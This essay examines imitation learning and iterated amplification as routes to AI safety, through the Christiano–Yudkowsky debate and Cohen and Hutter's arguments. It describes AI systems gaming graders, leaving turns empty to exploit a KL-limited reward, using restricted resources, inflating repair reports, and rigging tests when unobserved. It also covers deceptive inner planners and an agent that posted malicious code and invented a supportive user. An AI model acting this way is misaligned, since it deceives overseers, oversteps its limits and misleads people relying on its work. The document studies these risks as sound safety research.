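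In the next round, each assistant can handle 300 studies, so the doctor and 20 assistants could in principle cover 6,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the parts overlap and the doctor has to understand how they fit together. Christiano suggests that it may be more efficient to replace separate rounds with continuous training, in which the demonstrator always has access to the latest version of the learner.

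The assistants, having read the studies, also let the doctor tell a report with the right false-alarm figures from one that mixed up the two kinds, which the doctor could not have done alone. Each new learner therefore has an overseer who can consult several copies of its predecessor. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as a first step towards a similar scheme, in which models help people evaluate the next, more capable models.

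The same method could help when the learner cannot imitate the demonstrator, which is the problem Christiano's game with Hugh, Arthur and Eva was meant to solve. If the learner succeeds only by methods that no unaided person could use, such as tallying 100,000 simulated patients, a doctor with assistants could use them too. But assistance may also make the team too capable for the learner to copy. The doctor would then have to work more simply, as a teacher does with a beginner.

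The evidence for the method is limited. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei showed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that a learner could solve algorithmic problems by combining answers to easier ones. Those problems have exact answers and can be split in known ways, while dividing up an explanation takes judgement. Christiano thinks a convincing demonstration would need a task in which the person adds something a mechanical procedure could not, and he expects the data to be expensive. He suggests starting with board games, simple video games, drawings or music.

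### Can errors survive the combination?

A mistake in one of the doctor's 20 pages can end up in the report, and the learner will then imitate a report that contains it. Let $e_n$ be the chance that an assistant's work contains a serious error in round $n$, and let $c$ be the share of such errors that the doctor catches. If the errors are rare and independent, then with $k$ assistants

$$e_{n+1} \approx k\,(1 - c)\,e_n$$

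With 20 assistants, a 1% error rate and a doctor who catches 90% of errors, about 2% of the finished reports contain a serious error. That rises to 4% after a second round and 8% after a third, even if the learner imitates perfectly. The rate stays constant only if the doctor catches 95% of errors, and with more assistants the doctor must catch an even larger share. Asking three assistants the same question would help if their mistakes were independent, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives shared weights, data and training as reasons to expect AI systems' errors to be more correlated than people's.

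Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more fundamental objection in an exchange with Christiano. A system made of trustworthy parts isn't necessarily trustworthy. If thousands of honest people each followed a few rules for writing symbols on paper, they could together run a computer program that none of them understood, and their honesty would have no effect on what the program did. Similarly, an assistant that checks one table of false-alarm rates can't tell whether the finished report will mislead the government.

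He also argued that the combined system might become capable by optimising for something that nobody intended. The doctor might ask for 100 drafts of each page and keep the one that the other assistants rate highest, and those assistants might do the same with their own subtasks. The whole system would then be searching an enormous number of texts for ones that win approval. It could overoptimise for approval, just as a policy overoptimises a reward model, even though every assistant was trying to help. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently powerful search of this kind to find texts that manipulate the agents judging them.

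Christiano modeled the scheme on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo used a network to suggest moves and a search to look ahead from them. The search found better moves than the network alone, and training could then teach the network to suggest those moves directly. Yudkowsky replied that the rules of Go determine who has won, so a formal test at the end of the search keeps the process directed at winning. A report on screening has no such test. If the doctor and the assistants share a mistaken idea of what makes a report good, further rounds may only help them pursue it more effectively.

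Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts do not guarantee a trustworthy whole, but said his argument did not depend on such a guarantee. In his view, systems go wrong because of particular kinds of optimisation. He wants to start with weak agents that do none of the harmful kinds, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. In the screening example, the doctor could divide the question and compare the answers, but should not search thousands of drafts for the one that wins the most approval. Christiano accepted that the scheme fails if only harmful optimisation can produce the necessary ability.

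Christiano also did not expect the learner to imitate the team exactly. He relied on the overseer being more capable than the learner and having some access to its thinking, and on separate methods for finding situations in which the learner would behave badly. Meeting the first requirement means solving the informed oversight problem, which he described as hard but saw no reason to consider hopeless.

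Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano was about how far people can divide intellectual work. Yudkowsky doubted that any number of people could invent an advanced technique for training neural networks if each worked for only one day and had to learn algebra that day, unless they blindly followed a procedure that none of them understood. Christiano thought they might, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. To test this on an explanation, researchers could compare a report assembled from many short pieces of work with one by an expert who had spent a year reading all the studies, and ask that expert to look for errors in both.

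## Whether imitation is safer than maximising a score

Christiano hoped that imitation would be useful for tasks without a test and also safer than training a system to maximise a score. A system that searches for the highest-scoring plan may choose one that does great harm if the harm doesn't lower the score. A system that acts like a careful person should reject that plan.

### Christiano's premises

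His safety argument for the game with Hugh, Arthur and Eva, on Arbital, has three premises:

1. Hugh is the only player who chooses actions for their effects on the world. Training adjusts Arthur and Eva only to do better in a guessing game.
2. Hugh is very unlikely to choose an action with catastrophic consequences.
3. If Eva can recognise such an action, it will count the action as evidence that Arthur produced it. Arthur therefore loses points by choosing it, and developers can block any action that Eva attributes to Arthur.

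Christiano concludes that the scheme makes a "carefully engineered catastrophe" much less likely.

The game rewards only Hugh for effects on the world, but a learner may find an unexpected way to earn its own reward. Arthur, the learner, gains whenever Eva, the discriminator, guesses wrong, so a very capable Arthur could gain by tampering with the computer that runs Eva. Ordinary adversarial training gives a learner little chance to discover this, because the discriminator affects it only through small adjustments after each output. Some practical versions of the game do reward the learner for achieving a result. For example, VARL, the method of Damani and colleagues, rewards a bug fix only if it passes a test.

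Whether the demonstrator would avoid a catastrophe depends on who it is. Developers often use another language model, and its faults can pass to the learner. koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, fine-tuned small models on the reasoning and answers of a model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. The small models also learned to rationalise breaking a rule, and this could happen even when the rules allowed every answer in their training data.

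The premise about Eva fails for any harm that Eva can't recognise, which is the informed oversight problem again. Even when Eva does recognise a catastrophe, Arthur loses only 1 point, the same as for an explanation with a telltale sentence rhythm. If Eva can always identify Arthur for some trivial reason, Arthur loses 1 point whatever it does, so it has no incentive within the game to avoid a catastrophe. Developers could still block everything that Eva attributes to Arthur, but that would block Arthur's useful work too.

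A learner might also behave well only when it notices a test. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano said that AI systems can do this and already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). His proposal for rare, random checks offers some protection against this.

### The general case for imitation

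*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a broader argument that does not depend on Eva. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human in both respects. An advanced system that has learned to predict human actions will probably imitate people well, so it will probably neither take control nor let everyone die.

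The argument is about extinction and does not rule out smaller harms. Cohen and Hutter think it leaves anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction with the burden of explaining how training towards such a safe target could go so wrong. They answer six attempts to explain this, including two by Yudkowsky and one by Christiano himself.

### Planning inside the imitator

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a very good predictor has to decide what to attend to and what to think about, and that these decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so he argued that the part of the system making these decisions would try to take control. In 2023 he added that a system able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan.

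Cohen and Hutter reply that this inner planner has only ever affected a computation that ends once the prediction is made. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to plan for effects on Earth. A simulated plan also does nothing until something carries it out. For example, an imitator might work out which emails a manager would send to have computers manufactured without sending any of them.

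In an online exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that training on human thought produces, in the limit, a powerful inner optimiser that figures out how to imitate people. Christiano agreed that this could happen, but thought the important question was whether it would happen before AI systems surpassed people. He also distinguished optimisation aimed at imitating people well from optimisation that a learner does because the people it imitates do it. For example, a learner might plan how best to predict a doctor's next sentence, or it might plan an explanation because it is copying a doctor who plans one.

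Christiano thought the language models of the time planned mostly because they copied people who plan. The easiest way to make them solve a hard problem was to have them imitate a person solving it, so nobody had to devise a situation in which they could predict a person only by solving the problem themselves. He considered this weak evidence that the more dangerous kind of planning would come later, but did not think anyone could settle the timing by argument alone.

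### Other ways an imitator might go wrong

David Krueger objected in 2019 that a learner may find a simpler rule than the one humans follow. "Achieve the goal in the best possible way" is often a shorter description than "achieve the goal as a person would". For example, a learner that studies doctors who nearly always get their patients to understand a test result might learn to make patients understand by any means available, and the most reliable means could include taking control of people.

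Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to explain all its data, which include no one taking over the world to secure a goal. A rule that people behave normally in most situations but plan perfectly in a few is more complicated than the truth. Krueger has since suggested that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and that it would be dangerous in between. This period would be most dangerous if the network were already acting in the world during training.

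Evan Hubinger and his co-authors described a different possibility in 2019. A network might contain a planner that has its own goal and knows that it is in training. If it imitated people badly, training would change its parameters, and perhaps its goal. It would therefore behave the same as an honest imitator until developers deployed it, and then pursue its own goal.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the original paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, though Hubinger holds that the argument applies to any kind of training. Cohen and Hutter also give two reasons to doubt the argument for imitators. First, nothing in the training data requires the planner to believe in a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network. Second, the planner only approves the imitation during training. A fixed "yes" could do this equally well, so training should gradually replace the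 planner with something more useful. They admit that the second reason depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. The first looks weaker for language models, which learn from many texts that explain how developers train and use such models.

In 2016, Christiano made an argument that he claims only may be correct. Among the many explanations a careful predictor considers for its data is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting it. They hope the predictor will trust them and repeat a well-timed false prediction that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from all those worth influencing, and that an explanation that picks out our world directly is simpler because it leaves out the beings.

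### A machine that cannot match the person

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator will imitate well. Christiano questions this in *Against mimicry*, also on Arbital. He says copying is attractive mainly because a system that copies you "never does anything you wouldn't do", which is a simple and robust way to rule out most catastrophes. But he expects that most realistic systems will not be able to match people exactly in any rich domain. The guarantee does not hold for such systems, because their behaviour depends on how they approximate the person they are copying.

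Users also wouldn't always want a guarantee of human behaviour, because the best available behaviour may be something the person never does, such as stacking the blocks slowly. The greatest danger is uneven abilities. Christiano warns that a system might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them. An evaluator could not trust its own judgement of such a system, and imitation would not keep the system's behaviour human.

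This objection is weaker now for short texts, because language models can imitate many writers closely. It still applies fully to demonstrators who use AI assistants, because their work may always be somewhat beyond the learner's ability.

### Maximising a score while staying close to an imitator

Developers can combine the two approaches by maximising a score while penalising the learner for departing from an imitator's behaviour. Some such limit is needed in theory, because *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that if the learner may adopt any policy, no proxy that differs meaningfully from the true goal is safe from exploitation. Developers therefore have to restrict the policies or the amount of optimisation.

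The usual restriction is the KL penalty from reinforcement learning on human comparisons. It would work well if the imitator were perfect, because an action the demonstrator never takes would carry an infinite penalty. Real imitators are imperfect, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*.

Suppose a doctor never tells patients to ignore a positive result. An imitator that has seen a limited number of the doctor's explanations can't be sure of this, so it gives the advice 1% of the time and otherwise writes exactly like the doctor. Now suppose a flawed score rewards the advice, and the learner gives it every time:

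$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{doctor} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = \log \frac{1}{0.99} \approx 0.01$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{learner} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) = \log \frac{1}{0.01} \approx 4.6$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{learner} \,\|\, \text{doctor}) = \infty$$

Imitation training makes the first number small and the penalty limits the second, but neither limits the third, which is the one that matters for safety.

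Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. A careful predictor can't rule out that a person would start following some simple new rule after an event that has never happened before. As a result, some policy can always earn nearly the maximum score while staying fairly close to the predictor, however safe the demonstrator was. Extra demonstrations reduce the problem extremely slowly. The proof concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so they also ran an experiment with a language model.

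In the experiment, the learner played a teacher in a written conversation, and a copy of the language model Mixtral played the student. The learner received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral was also the imitator, and the researchers limited the learner's total KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 over the whole conversation.

With a limit of 20, the learner began leaving its turns empty. The student then left its turns empty too, and the scoring program gave empty replies a neutral 0.5. The learner also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty turns into the conversation. With a limit of 10, it left its turns empty only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the learner limited to 10, and in 89% with the one limited to 20.

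If the imitator gives an event a probability of 1 in 22,000, a divergence of 10 is enough for the learner to make it certain. The researchers doubt that teachers keep silent like this in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. The learner had therefore stayed fairly close to the imitator but moved far from the people the imitator copied.

### Why closeness word by word is not enough

Silence added little to the divergence because the imitator predicts each step from the steps before it. Suppose the imitator gives the first silent turn a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10, and every later one 9 in 10. The first turn then adds about 6.9 to the divergence, the second 2.3, and each later one 0.1. Ten silent turns add about 10 in total, or 1 per turn, while a hundred add about 20, or 0.2 per turn. The longer conversation looks closer to normal when measured by the average per turn, although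 the teacher is silent throughout both. In the experiment, longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence had at least as large a share of empty replies. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend watching the total divergence, not the average per token.

The effects of small changes can also add up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a program to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. By giving slightly less insulin at each step, a learner can stay close to the original program's actions yet leave patients with dangerous glucose levels. The paper compares a KL penalty on single actions with a KL penalty on the learner's whole pattern of situations and actions. The table gives the true reward in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better.

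| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Original program | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on single actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The penalty on single actions prevented disaster but brought no improvement. The broader penalty recovered most of the possible gain. It needs a discriminator to estimate how far the learner's overall behaviour has moved, as in Ho and Ermon's imitation method. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one reply to one request, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

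A stricter penalty can stop cheating but also keep the model from improving. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited a flaw in its grader 49.8% of the time. A strong KL penalty reduced this to zero, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of where it started. In Damani and colleagues' flawed number puzzle, none of the KL penalties they tried stopped the cheating.

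Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps several plausible theories of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the doctor would never tell a patient to ignore a positive result under one of the theories, the imitator gives that advice a probability of zero. When the theories assign different probabilities, the lowest ones add up to less than one, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. With high probability, this imitator never makes an action more likely than the demonstrator does, so a system that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the demonstrator. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator for large models.

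### What current training implies

In November 2026 Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", meaning that AI systems would pursue goals and people would be powerless to stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

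Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, warned that training rewards systems for high scores without teaching them to really help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was an agent based on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation. When the software's maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented a supportive user to make its request look reasonable. Programmers seldom do this, so a system that imitated them well would be unlikely to do it either, but a single incident can't show which part of the agent's training was responsible.

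*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) offers more direct evidence because it compares models before and after training on a task's reward. In one task, training increased the amount of real work but also sharply increased the unauthorised use of a restricted resource. In another, where the reward depended on reports of repairs, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse. The original model already committed some of the violations, so imitation alone had not made it entirely safe, but training on rewards made those violations more frequent and led to others on tasks where it had shown none.

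Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains such results by comparing reward with expected penalty, as with faults raters seldom notice. If breaking a safety rule earns more than the expected penalty, training favours treating the rule as an obstacle. Further training can then reduce safety by making the model better at avoiding detection. Separate training in good behaviour may not help if the model can distinguish it from other training.

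Models can also behave well during a test for different reasons. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could rig the tests for its code but refrains because it reasons that a grader would probably notice. That model would have a reason to cheat if it came to believe that no grader was looking, whereas an imitator that leaves the tests alone because programmers usually do would not.

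Most current language models learn first by imitation and then from rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects leave out the KL penalty. Cohen and Hutter suggest that regulators treat imitators more leniently than agents that plan for long-term rewards, but a model trained both ways does not fit neatly into either group. Their argument applies best to a model that has only learned to predict people. It becomes weaker as training on rewards moves the model further from what people do, or when the demonstrations come from another model that has trained on rewards.

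In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that fixing exploits and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he didn't expect better scoring to solve the problem for good. He thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.
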